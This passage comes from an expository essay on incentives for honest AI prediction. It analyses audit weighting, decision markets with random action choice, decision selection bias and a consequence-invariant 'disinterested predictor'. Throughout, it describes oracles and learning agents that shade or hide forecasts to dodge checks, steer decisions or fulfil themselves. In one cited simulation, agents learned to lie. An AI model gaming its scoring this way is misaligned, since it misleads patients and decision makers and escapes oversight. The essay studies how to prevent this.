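| Uniform 5% audit sample only | 0.1375 | 0.1393 |
| Ordinary tests and 5% audits, weighted | 0.1375 | 0.1393 |

Weighting cannot help when the probability of checking is zero. If the chance of a biopsy equals the reported risk, a report of 0 guarantees that no biopsy is done, so there is no result to weight. The clinic first has to set a minimum audit rate above zero.

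The audit probabilities must also be right. If some patients whom the oracle rated at 0.29 refuse their audit biopsies, and the clinic drops them but keeps the weight at 20, the expected loss from hiding falls in proportion to the share of audits lost. Honesty has only a small advantage, so hiding becomes the better strategy again once the clinic loses more than about one in 64 of these audits.

Ordinary tests are harder to weight if doctors don't follow the threshold exactly. A doctor who orders a biopsy after feeling a lump uses information that may not be in the clinic's records, and without it nobody can calculate the right weight. Shen and colleagues raise this problem for the cardiac patients, whose outcomes are missing partly because of what doctors noticed at the bedside. The uniform audit sample avoids the problem in the clinic because its probabilities come only from the draw, but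 no audit can recover the cardiac patients' missing outcomes.

### The price in noise

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) compare the method to grading by a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each student's exam. If some questions are more likely to be picked, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being picked and dividing the mark on the picked question by its chance. Each student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

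Marks from random grading are fair on average, but a student's actual mark can be far from the expected one. On an exam with ten one-point questions, an assistant might grade one question at random and multiply its mark by ten. A student with nine correct answers then has an expected mark of 9, but has a 90% chance of getting 10 and a 10% chance of getting 0.

Zhou and colleagues give the exact variance. If L is the loss when someone checks the answer and ε is the audit probability, the weighted loss has variance

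E[L²]/ε − (E[L])².

When the oracle honestly reports a patient's true risk of 0.35, its loss is 0.4225 if the patient has cancer and 0.1225 otherwise. The variance of this loss is 0.0205 if every patient is checked. If each patient instead has a 5% chance of being checked, and checked losses are multiplied by 20, the weighted loss is zero 95% of the time and otherwise 8.45 or 2.45. Its variance is 0.0722/0.05 − 0.0518 ≈ 1.39, about 68 times as large. In Zhou and colleagues' two test environments, auditing 10% of proposals raised the variance of the models' payments to 15.4 and 30.1 times its level under full auditing, and over half the rounds had no audit.

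Much of the extra variance comes from randomness in how many patients are selected. If the clinic instead selects exactly 5% of its patients and averages their losses, the factor falls from 68 to 20.

Even so, the clinic needs many patients. As with erased answers, it has to check roughly 1,000 lower-risk patients to distinguish the honest report from 0.29, so at a 5% audit rate it has to see about 20,000. This assumes that it can score both reports on the same people. If two versions of the oracle serve different patients, the clinic needs about 19,000 audits for each version, or some 370,000 lower-risk patients.

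Short trials can therefore favour the wrong oracle. Suppose the clinic uses weighted audits and compares oracles on a single group of 100 patients. If an oracle hides the fifty lower-risk patients, there is about a 41% chance that the audits find no cancer among them. When that happens, its measured loss will almost always be lower than an honest oracle's. An honest oracle has the better expected score, but a developer who keeps whichever version did best last month would often keep the one that hides patients.

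Lowering the audit rate makes all of this worse. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) likewise notes that when a decision maker chooses actions at random, machine learning needs arbitrarily large amounts of data if the probabilities are arbitrarily small.

Predictions from a second model can reduce the noise without more biopsies. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) discusses a method called prediction-powered inference. The clinic would use another model to guess the oracle's loss on every patient, average those guesses, and add a correction from the audited patients, weighting each error in the guesses by the inverse of that patient's audit probability. Bad guesses add noise but don't bias the result, so the oracle's incentive stays intact.

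For patients whose risk the oracle honestly reports as 0.35, guessing a loss of 0.2275 every time reduces the variance from 68 to 20 times its fully checked level. In the earlier example, where 40 of every 100 such patients have a lump that the oracle cannot observe, a model that takes the lump into account reduces it to 15 times that level.

### Spot checks in practice

Several 2026 studies use these methods to evaluate AI systems and medical algorithms. They aim to estimate performance accurately, so they provide evidence that the statistics work, but not that audits keep a strategic oracle honest.

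*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) studies algorithms that flag patients from electronic health records. In its simulations, reviewers check every flagged patient but only a sample of the others. Estimates that ignored this difference were substantially biased across 162 scenarios. Correcting for it with the known sampling probabilities left negligible bias in overall accuracy and a bias of about 0.005 in sensitivity, the share of true cases that the algorithm catches. Estimates of sensitivity became more biased when the chance of a review also depended on the patient's true condition, as it does when a doctor can feel a lump and is more likely to order a test.

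Some auditors deliberately oversample rare cases because these are often the most informative. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) evaluates a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A clinician reviewed about equal numbers of cases from four groups, although one group made up 82.1% of the 552 cases and another 4.0%. To estimate agreement across all the cases, the study weighted each review from the largest group by about 3.3 and each from the smallest by about 0.16.

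*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) estimates how often clinical AI systems reach an acceptable final answer after making an unsafe decision. It does this by applying inverse-probability weights to physicians' reviews of the steps that led to the diagnosis.

Companies often review conversations because a user complained or a filter flagged them, so the probability of any given conversation being sampled is unknown. Kawano and colleagues show how this can bias results, using a dataset in which users had rated every response from a set of language models. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong answer without removing the bias.

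Even a properly random audit is only as accurate as the check it uses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels a random sample of content. The company estimates the model's error rates on further subsamples drawn with known probabilities. When violations are rare, false positives distort the result most.

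The same would happen if the clinic replaced biopsies with a cheap scan that catches 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. The oracle would do best by predicting the scan result. For a patient with a true risk of 0.35, its best report would be 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.02 ≈ 0.33. For a patient with a true risk of 0.01, it would be about 0.029, nearly three times the true risk.

### Audits do not stop an oracle from changing outcomes

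Sampling audits stop an oracle from steering which answers people check. They do not stop it from steering what happens. If traders make whatever probability the stock market oracle gives come true, then even when someone checks every answer, the expected Brier loss of reporting p is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The loss is zero at 0 and at 1, so the oracle does best by announcing one of the two with certainty. Audited answers have this problem, unlike unread ones.

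*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction can influence its own outcome, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once people have heard the report.

Audits also don't remove rewards that come from outside the score. The models on Zhou and colleagues' platform benefit when the platform selects their proposals. When that benefit was their only payoff, 95.8% of the models that would have missed the cutoff raised their stated confidence enough to pass it. Adding a Brier score reduced this share to 51.6%. Small lies reduce accuracy so little that even a small benefit can make them worthwhile. In the clinic, any outside benefit worth more than 0.0036 per untested patient would again make 0.29 the better report.

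### Audits as punishment

"Audit" can also mean an investigation that penalises liars. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an authority that sets an audit probability for each possible report and fines agents it catches misreporting. Making the audit probability depend on the report is reasonable there because honest agents are not fined, whereas under the Brier rule even an honest oracle can be penalised when its answer is checked.

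Penalties can make a small number of checks effective. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), an AI agent supports its proposals with structured claims, and an audit fails if any claim it checks breaks a rule or contradicts the evidence. Random checks on a few claims kept safety outcomes close to those under full audits. But a strategic agent could still influence what auditors were able to check by making narrower or more cautious claims, which left less to catch.

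Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether penalties can stop a forecaster from steering outcomes. Let q be the event's probability before the forecast and p the forecast. In one version of the model, the event drifts toward the forecast, and its probability becomes

φ(p) = αp + (1 − α)q,

where α measures the forecast's influence. The forecaster receives f(p) if the event happens and f(1 − p) if it doesn't. An audit may also catch a misreport, with a probability D(p, q) that is zero for an honest forecast and grows as p moves away from q. A forecaster who is caught pays a penalty C. The expected reward is

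φ(p)f(p) + (1 − φ(p))f(1 − p) − C × D(p, q).

Chan proves that no strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal in this model, however large the penalty, unless q is 0, 0.5 or 1. The chance of getting caught is lowest at the honest forecast, so a tiny lie adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. It also barely reduces the expected reward for accuracy, because the rule is proper. The only remaining effect is that the lie changes the event's probability, which changes the reward at a rate of α[f(q) − f(1 − q)]. This rate is not zero, because a strictly proper rule rewards a correct forecast more when it was more confident. The clinic's formula has the same structure, with a change in the checking probability in place of the change in the event's probability.

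For the Brier score, Chan finds the best forecast exactly. If the chance of detection is s(p − q)²/2 and the penalty is large enough for a single peak, the best forecast is

p = q + α(2q − 1)/(sC + 2 − 4α),

or the nearest end of the range if this falls outside 0 to 1. Take α = 0.5, s = 2 and an event with a probability of 0.7. With a penalty of 1, the best forecast is 0.80, which raises the event's actual probability to 0.75. A penalty of 10 brings the best forecast down to 0.71, and a penalty of 100 to 0.701. Higher penalties shrink the lie without ever removing it.

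Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster the same amount whatever happens, instead of paying for accuracy. The forecast then affects only the chance of a penalty, which is lowest when the forecaster is honest. For a human expert, this amounts to a salary with a fine for misreporting. Chan doubts that this would work for algorithms, because it is unclear how to fine them. A developer could subtract a penalty from an AI system's training reward, but would still need a way to detect the misreport.

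Chan acknowledges that the model assumes the auditor knows something about the true probability. A single biopsy cannot provide that knowledge, since a tumour is consistent with a risk of either 0.29 or 0.35. About 250 audits of patients whose true risk was 0.35 but whom the oracle had rated at 0.29 would probably reveal the difference, because the observed cancer rate would be about two standard errors above the reported risk.

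That test works because the clinic's reports don't affect who has cancer. When forecasts affect outcomes, the results no longer show the original probability. In the example above, an event with an original probability of 0.70 happens 75% of the time after a forecast of 0.80, so an auditor who looked only at outcomes would see an error of 0.05 instead of 0.10. If α were 1, events would happen as often as the oracle said they would, and the auditor would find no error.

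## Choosing actions at random so that every prediction can be tested

An audit cannot test a forecast about an action that nobody took, such as a loan that the lender refused. An oracle asked to predict the result of each possible action may therefore gain by talking people out of one of them. The remedy is to choose the action at random and give every available action some chance of being chosen, a property called full support.

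### Talking down the better action

Othman and Sandholm described the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), with an example that *Joint Scoring Rules* repeats. A decision maker can take one of two actions and asks an expert how likely each is to succeed. The expert knows that the first succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25%. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast and scores that forecast with the logarithmic scoring rule.

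If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected score is

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693.

If the expert reports 20% for the first action and an honest 25% for the second, the decision maker takes the second. The expected score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562.

The lie improves the expert's score and halves the decision maker's chance of success. The expert isn't penalized for the false 20% prediction, because nobody takes the first action and the prediction is never tested. The expert scores better on the second action only because a likely failure is easier to predict than a coin flip.

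The "max" rule, as Othman and Sandholm call it, is to always take the action with the best forecast. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier and logarithmic rules do. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the max rule picks the best action and that the expert gives an honest forecast for that action.

An asymmetric rule can make random choice unnecessary by rewarding success. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that offers a single expert a share of its profit and asks which investment to make. The expert then wants what the company wants, so the company can follow the advice every time. But the expert has no reason to describe the rejected investments accurately. The decision maker also has to specify what counts as success, which Rubi Hudson considers difficult in general in *Joint Scoring Rules*.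 A further drawback for an oracle is that a share of the profit gives it a stake in what happens, not only in predicting it.

### Solar or wind

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Experts take turns forecasting what would follow from each possible action, and the decision maker acts on the final forecasts. Each expert earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it, so they gain only by improving on the previous forecast. Experts earn nothing for forecasts about actions the decision maker does not take.

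Chen and colleagues show how this can fail when a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market's current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will pick whichever investment looks better after this expert reports.

The example uses the quadratic score, a version of the Brier rule in which higher is better. Correcting a forecast from p₀ to the honest probability q raises the expected score by 2(p₀ − q)², so correcting the solar forecast raises it by 2(1/3)² = 2/9.

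An honest expert never receives it. If the expert reports that solar has a 1/3 chance of a profit, the company chooses wind and pays the expert nothing, because the expert has not improved the prediction for wind. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar and the expert can expect to earn 2/9. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

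### Dividing by the probability of the action

Suppose the company instead chooses its investment at random, with probability 0.95 for the one with the better final forecast and 0.05 for the other. It then divides the expert's payment by the probability it gave to the investment it chose.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind 95% of the time and pays nothing. The other 5% of the time, it chooses solar and pays an average of (2/9)/0.05 ≈ 4.44. The expert's expected payment is therefore 0.05 × 4.44 = 2/9, the full value of the correction.

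If the expert lies about wind, the company usually chooses solar, and the correction again contributes 2/9. But 5% of the time the company chooses wind and finds out how it performs. Forecasting zero instead of the accurate 2/5 then reduces the expert's payment by an average of 2(2/5)² = 0.32, or 6.4 after dividing by 0.05. This lowers the expected payment by 0.05 × 6.4 = 0.32, to about −0.098.

| How the company chooses and pays | Honest reports | Wind reported as hopeless |
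|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better forecast | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0.95 and 0.05, without division | 0.011 | 0.195 |
| 0.95 and 0.05, with division | 0.222 | −0.098 |

The middle row shows that random choice alone does not remove the incentive to lie. The company might test either forecast, yet the expert still earns nearly 18 times as much by lying. A smaller lie would earn even more, because the expert only has to lower the forecast for wind to just below 1/3. Without the division, the company would have to choose the investment with the worse forecast about 49% of the time to remove the incentive.

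The division makes the rare payments twenty times as large. An honest expert would ordinarily gain 2/3 of a unit if solar made a loss and lose 2/3 if it made a profit. With the division, the expert gains or loses 13.3 units.

### Why every action needs a chance

An ordinary scoring rule uses only the forecast and the outcome. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) introduced decision scoring rules, which also use the action taken and how likely the decision maker was to take it. The paper pairs such a rule with a decision rule, which turns the final forecasts into a probability for each action.

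The pair is strictly proper if an honest forecast has a higher expected score than any other, and a forecast's expected score does not depend on the probabilities the decision maker uses. The second condition removes any reason to steer the choice.

A strictly proper pair must have full support. Otherwise, two experts could disagree only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given report would then have the same expected score for both, so the same report would be best for both, even though their honest reports differ.

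Full support is also sufficient if the decision maker weights the scores. Take any strictly proper scoring rule S, and let φₐ be the probability of action a, pₐ the forecast for it and qₐ the honest probability. The expected score after division is

Σ φₐ × S(pₐ, qₐ)/φₐ = Σ S(pₐ, qₐ),

where the sums run over all the actions. The probabilities cancel, leaving the total the expert would expect if the decision maker could take every action and score every forecast. This is the inverse-probability weighting of the clinic's audits, with taking an action in place of ordering a biopsy.

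In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues go further and describe every strictly proper pair. Their result extends the Savage representation to a whole table of forecasts, P, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. A pair is strictly proper exactly when the decision rule has full support and some strictly convex function G gives the score for action a and outcome o as

G(P) − G′(P)·P + G′ₐₒ(P)/φₐ.

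Here G′(P) is a table of G's slopes, G′ₐₒ(P) is its entry for that action and outcome, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Only the last term depends on what happened, and it is the one divided by φₐ. For an expert whose honest table is Q, the expected score is

G(P) + G′(P)·(Q − P).

The expected score is the height, at Q, of the tangent to G at P. Because G is strictly convex, a tangent at any point other than Q lies below G at Q, so the expected score is highest when P equals Q. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts about every action therefore needs the division, whatever score they use.

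These results apply to markets, where a later expert may change the forecasts that determine the action. A lone oracle knows that its report will set the probabilities, which allows a few exceptions to full support. The decision maker can give an action zero probability at a forecast where all of G's slopes for that action are zero. With one simple choice of G, the company could rule out solar when the oracle put solar's chance of a profit at exactly 50%, but not at 49.9% or 50.1%.

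Chen and colleagues prove that the exceptions always form a nowhere dense set, meaning that any region of possible forecasts, however small, contains a smaller region with no exceptions. They doubt that the exceptions are useful in practice, because a company wants to avoid investments with bad forecasts, and those forecasts will almost always lie outside the set.

Human experts may also dislike a scheme that can leave them owing money. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) replaces the scores with contracts that traders pay for in advance. A contract on solar pays $1/φ if the company chooses solar and makes a profit, and nothing otherwise. With φ at 0.05 it pays $20, so a trader who puts the chance of a profit at 1/3 values it at 0.05 × 1/3 × $20 ≈ $0.33. An ordinary prediction market contract that pays $1 if there is a profit would be worth the same. Unlike in Hanson's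 original proposal, buyers get no refund if the company chooses wind.

### What random choice costs

Randomising barely lowers the company's chance of a profit. Taking the worse investment 5% of the time reduces that chance from 40% to 39.7%, whereas believing the expert's lie and always choosing solar reduces it to 33.3%. Randomising would do far more harm to the patients in care after cardiac arrest, because giving every action some chance of being chosen would mean withdrawing life support from some people whom doctors expected to recover.

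Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random. Chen and colleagues concede that the commitment may not be credible, but point out that the decision maker can set the favoured action's probability as close to one as they like. Disasters would then be rare, but it remains unclear whether the decision maker would carry out a terrible action if it were drawn. An oracle that expects them to draw again instead can exploit this.

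Suppose the company overrules the draw whenever it lands on an investment with a forecast below 10%, but still divides payments by 0.95 or 0.05. An expert who gives wind a forecast below 10% can then be sure that the company will choose solar. The expert's expected payment is (2/9)/0.95 ≈ 0.234, compared with 0.222 for honesty, so the expert again earns more by lying.

The company could instead remove unacceptable investments from the list before asking for forecasts, so that no forecast affects which investments are on it. But it would have to recognise those investments without the oracle's help. Hudson's own proposal, which has several predictors compete with each other, lets the decision maker leave the worst actions out of the random draw.

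Hudson also objects that decision makers may not know the exact probability that they would take each action. Chen and colleagues have a good answer. The decision maker can read the forecasts first, then choose any probabilities above zero, use them to draw an action, and use the same probabilities to score the forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer add that forecasters do not need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. This answer works only if the decision maker actually draws the action at random. If a doctor simply decides on a treatment, nobody can say how likely the doctor was to choose a different one.

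The reply about credibility also worsens the shortage of data that small probabilities cause. The clinic needed about 1,000 results to tell 0.35 from 0.29. If a decision maker takes an action only once in 10,000 decisions, collecting that many results requires about ten million decisions.

The payments also grow as an action's probability shrinks. Chen and colleagues (2011) show that the decision maker's worst-case loss has no limit if that probability can come arbitrarily close to zero. With solar's opening forecast at 2/3, the most the company could owe its experts for solar is 8/9 of a unit before dividing by the probability of choosing solar. At a probability of 0.05 this becomes 17.8 units, and at 0.001 it becomes 889. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a budget and giving the preferred action the highest probability that the budget allows. An AI system's score isn't paid in money,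 but large, rare scores make its training noisy, as weighted audits do.

### Simulations with learning agents

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) tests how simple learning programs respond to these rules. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options, given some information about each, and sees only the result of the option it chose.

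The decision maker chose between two urns, each secretly red or blue, and wanted to pick a red one. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one third in a blue urn. Each round began with a prior probability for each urn. Each agent drew a ball, saw its colour and revised the previous agent's forecasts.

The decision maker picked the urn with the better final forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It paid each agent for its improvement in the logarithmic score, divided by the probability of choosing that urn. The agents learned by gradient ascent, making small adjustments that raised their expected payment.

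In groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15, with one ball each, the agents learned to produce final forecasts very close to those calculated correctly from all the balls. A single agent that saw every ball became about as accurate but, unlike the groups, took longer to learn when there were more balls. The decision maker still picked fewer red urns than it could have, because it went against the forecasts in 10% of rounds.

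Wang and Pfeiffer then removed the randomness, so that the decision maker always chose the urn with the better forecast. A lone agent with one ball has new information only about the urn it drew from, and gets a higher reward if the decision maker picks that urn. In some runs, the agent learned to respond to a red ball by reporting honestly on its own urn and giving too low a forecast for the other. In most runs, it learned to be honest about both, even though lying would have brought a higher reward.

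No agent learned the same trick after drawing a blue ball. A blue ball makes the urn it came from look worse, so the agent would have to understate the other urn by much more to change the decision. A lie too small to change the decision only makes the agent less accurate, so gradient ascent moves away from it. The same is true of the clinic's threshold, where crossing it would bring a gain but small steps towards it don't.

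With three agents and no randomness, the first agent learned to overstate both urns' chances and took the largest share of the payments. The other two corrected the exaggeration, and the decision maker did about as well as under random choice, but a single oracle would have no other agents to correct it.

The runs in which agents were honest are therefore weak evidence that deterministic choice is safe. Each agent had only twelve adjustable numbers, and what it learned depended on their starting values. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that a broader search method could find the advantageous lies that gradient ascent missed.

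### Honest forecasts that still mislead

Forecasts about actions can also mislead when every forecaster is honest, a problem Hanson calls decision selection bias. It arises when the decision depends on information the forecasters did not have, so the choice of action is evidence about the outcome.

Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, illustrates the problem with two coins. (Futarchy is Hanson's name for governing by decision markets.) Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

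Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B. If people discover that B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. Traders get their money back if people discover that B always lands tails, because its price falls and the organiser doesn't flip it. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that a user of the forecasting site Manifold set up this market, and that the price of B rose to about 90%.

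In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises only if new information arrives after people set the prices and before someone decides. Under the Manifold rules, B's nature was revealed a day before trading ended, so the final prices could reflect it. But Dynomight had also described a version in which nobody knows when trading will end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once, and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals B's nature.

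Either event is equally likely to come first. If B trades above A until then, its price U satisfies

U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U),

which gives U ≈ 0.74. If trading ends first, the organiser flips B, the wrong coin.

Hanson agrees that these prices are biased but thinks the problem is avoidable. Just before each possible decision, the organiser could open a market with three options: flip A, flip B or wait. In other cases, people with inside information about the decision could trade, so that the prices reflect what they know. Hanson also thinks serious cases are rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructs one in which market prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss. He then varies the relation between the two possible share prices and finds that most variants cause little trouble.

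These remedies fail if the decision maker knows something the forecasters don't, for example if the clinic's doctors feel a lump that is missing from the oracle's data.

Changing the payouts cannot help as long as the organiser cancels every bet on a coin whose price ends too low. Dynomight proves this by comparing two sets of beliefs that differ only about what would happen in the cancelled cases. Every bet has the same expected return under both, so a trader would pay the same price with either set of beliefs. Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that full support is necessary.

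Random choice removes the bias too, again only with weighting. Suppose the organiser reveals B's nature, then flips the favoured coin with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. A bet on B now counts 95% of the time if B always lands heads and 5% of the time if it always lands tails. Without weights, its fair price is

(0.59 × 0.95)/(0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05) ≈ 0.96.

If the organiser divides each trader's gain or loss by the probability of the flip, the fair price falls to 0.59.

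In Hanson's own version, traders bet only on what would follow if the decision were made at random. The decision maker rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide whether to change policy. Hanson expects this to work well but considers it a serious drawback that the coin sometimes forces through a change that traders expected to do worse than the current policy.

As a less demanding alternative, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise adopt. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, though estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. A reader of the post objected that the bets would need to be conditional on the decision having been random. The coin example supports this objection, since without weights a 5% lottery lowers B's price only from $1 to $0.96.

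## Fixing the labels before the predictor answers

Counterfactual scoring, audits and random choice all collect outcomes after the oracle has answered, and rely on chance to stop its answers from deciding which outcomes count. A developer can instead train and grade the oracle only on outcomes that people recorded before it gave any answers.

Suppose the clinic biopsies 1,000 patients before it has an oracle, then trains one on the results. The probability that a prediction is checked no longer depends on the report, so the oracle cannot avoid a check by reporting a risk below some threshold. For a patient in the lower-risk group, the honest report of 0.35 now has a better expected score than 0.29. Doctors may later send similar patients home because of a low report, but that cannot remove a result from the training data.

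Past events often provide such labels at no cost, as they did for AlphaBet.

### A predictor with no stake in what follows

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version of this approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had already suggested a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the world, and the 2026 paper turns this suggestion into formal requirements for the Scientist AI's predictor. Nobody has yet built a system that meets them all.

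Training starts from a fixed dataset, Dₙ, of n observations. Each record either states a fact, such as a measurement, or reports that someone made a claim. The predictor can therefore learn from a false claim without treating it as true. A prior, P₀, gives a probability to each possible causal model of the world before any data arrive, and favours models with short descriptions. The target for a question y in context x is the Bayesian posterior

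Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

which is the probability of y given x and everything in the dataset. The training objective must reach its minimum only when the predictor gives this probability for every question. The prior and the dataset thus settle the correct answers before anyone uses the predictor, although computing them may be very hard.

Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of deploying the predictor. The ban covers the choice between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. If the clinic tried two checkpoints for a month each and kept the one with the lower measured loss, it would choose a version that reports 0.29 for the lower-risk group over an honest one. Under the proposal, developers can compare checkpoints only on the fixed dataset.

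The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. For a public forecast, a separate program called the scaffold looks for a probability q that the predictor would still give, given that people will receive q. If several values qualify, as with the self-fulfilling stock market forecasts, the scaffold chooses among them using explicit rules that people can audit. Counterfactual scoring cannot provide such forecasts, because it rewards only predictions about a world where nobody reads the answer.

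### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance formally using a shuffle that exchanges possible futures. The shuffle must leave the past unchanged and preserve the prior probability of every event. For example, if someone will flip a fair coin tomorrow, a shuffle could exchange heads and tails.

Training is consequence-invariant if it would work in the same way after any such exchange, made in both the questions and the outcomes. A process that rewarded predictors whenever their deployment led to heads would fail, because after the exchange it would be rewarding tails. The posterior itself passes. Writing σ for the shuffle,

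Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, Dₙ) / P₀(σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x).

The middle step holds because the dataset belongs to the past, which the shuffle leaves alone, and because the shuffle preserves prior probabilities.

In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting a rise whenever it is below 10 and a fall whenever it is above. But a shuffle can swap up and down, turning 10 into −10. A consequence-invariant predictor must pull towards −10 on one side of zero as strongly as it pulls towards 10 on the other, so it cannot drive the number to 10 from every starting point. It could still drive the number to zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such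 symmetries the world has.

The formal definition adds little for the clinic. A future in which a patient has a biopsy usually has a different prior probability from one in which she does not, so no shuffle simply swaps the two. For protection, the clinic relies on the simpler rule that nothing after deployment can affect training.

Bengio and colleagues also use consequence-invariance to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. They group predictors by training loss and bound the chance of a dangerous one by

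C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor screens a chatbot's replies and must wrongly approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

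That reasoning does not apply in the clinic, where an error of 0.06, repeated across similar patients, is enough to stop doctors from testing a whole group. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover errors caused only by too little data.

### Why manipulating future data earns nothing

According to Bengio and colleagues, a predictor would gain nothing in its current training run by manipulating the collection of future data, because that run uses only the fixed dataset. This is hard to dispute within a single run. Reporting a low probability may prevent a biopsy, but the biopsy result would not have counted towards the predictor's score.

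The argument requires a closed dataset. The paper considers only causal models in which the predictor's deployed answers cannot have caused any of its training observations. A clinic that added last week's biopsies to the dataset halfway through training would break this condition.

The dataset and prior must also be neutral. If someone chose the records so that an accurate posterior would lead people towards a particular outcome, an honest predictor would serve that person's purpose. Bengio and colleagues think this is difficult and unlikely to happen by accident, but they do not analyze deliberate attacks on data selection.

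Ordinary selection is a more common problem. The paper treats the choice of what to observe as causally exogenous, meaning that nothing inside the model causes it. In a clinic, a doctor's suspicion or an earlier prediction often determines which tests are ordered. The predictor could learn about this from records of who ordered each test and why, but only if the dataset includes them.

The paper also requires the data to be informative: as the dataset grows, it must reveal as much about the world's causal structure as all the observable facts would. But a fact counts as observable only if someone might record it or could deduce it from facts that someone might record. If the clinic never tests anyone with a reported risk below 0.30, its data could meet this requirement without including any biopsies from those patients.

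### When old answers shape new data

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add what they observe after deployment to a larger dataset and use it in a later training run. The clinic's next predictor could then learn from biopsies that its predecessor's reports led to, but it would lack the results of biopsies that those reports prevented. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which a model's training data depend on decisions based on earlier predictions. It also describes loops in which a group supplies fewer and fewer cases until it disappears from the data.

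The data in this loop can be badly biased, but the loop gives neither predictor an incentive to lie. The old predictor's training ended before its reports affected anyone. The new predictor's training began after the dataset was complete, so it cannot change the data.

Suppose the clinic's first dataset contains biopsies from 50 lower-risk patients, and the predictor reports the share who had cancer. If the true risk is 0.35, there is about a 19% chance that 14 or fewer had it, which gives a report of 0.28 or less. After a report that low, doctors stop testing the group, so no new results correct the error. If the report had been 0.42 by chance, doctors would have continued testing, and the new results would have brought the estimate down. The clinic corrects overestimates but not underestimates, so its predictors will tend to underestimate risk even if they are all honest.

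The predictor could decline to answer when it has little data, as Bengio and colleagues recommend for high-stakes decisions. In the clinic, this helps only if doctors test patients for whom the predictor gives no risk estimate. In their safety analysis, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding carries its own risks need separate treatment.

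An incentive can return if someone compares training runs. Imagine a hospital group with two clinics, each of which trains a new predictor every year on its own biopsies. At one clinic, the first predictor happened to underestimate the risk of the lower-risk group, so the next dataset contains only higher-risk patients. The predictor trained on that dataset has an average loss of 0.0475, compared with 0.1375 for the other clinic's new predictor. If the group adopts the first clinic's training method because of its better score, it rewards that method for keeping patients whose results are hard to predict out of the data. Each run used a fixed dataset, but the comparison depended on how the earlier predictors had affected which patients were included. The group could avoid this by testing both methods on the same dataset, collected without either predictor's influence.

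### Learning only from approved loans

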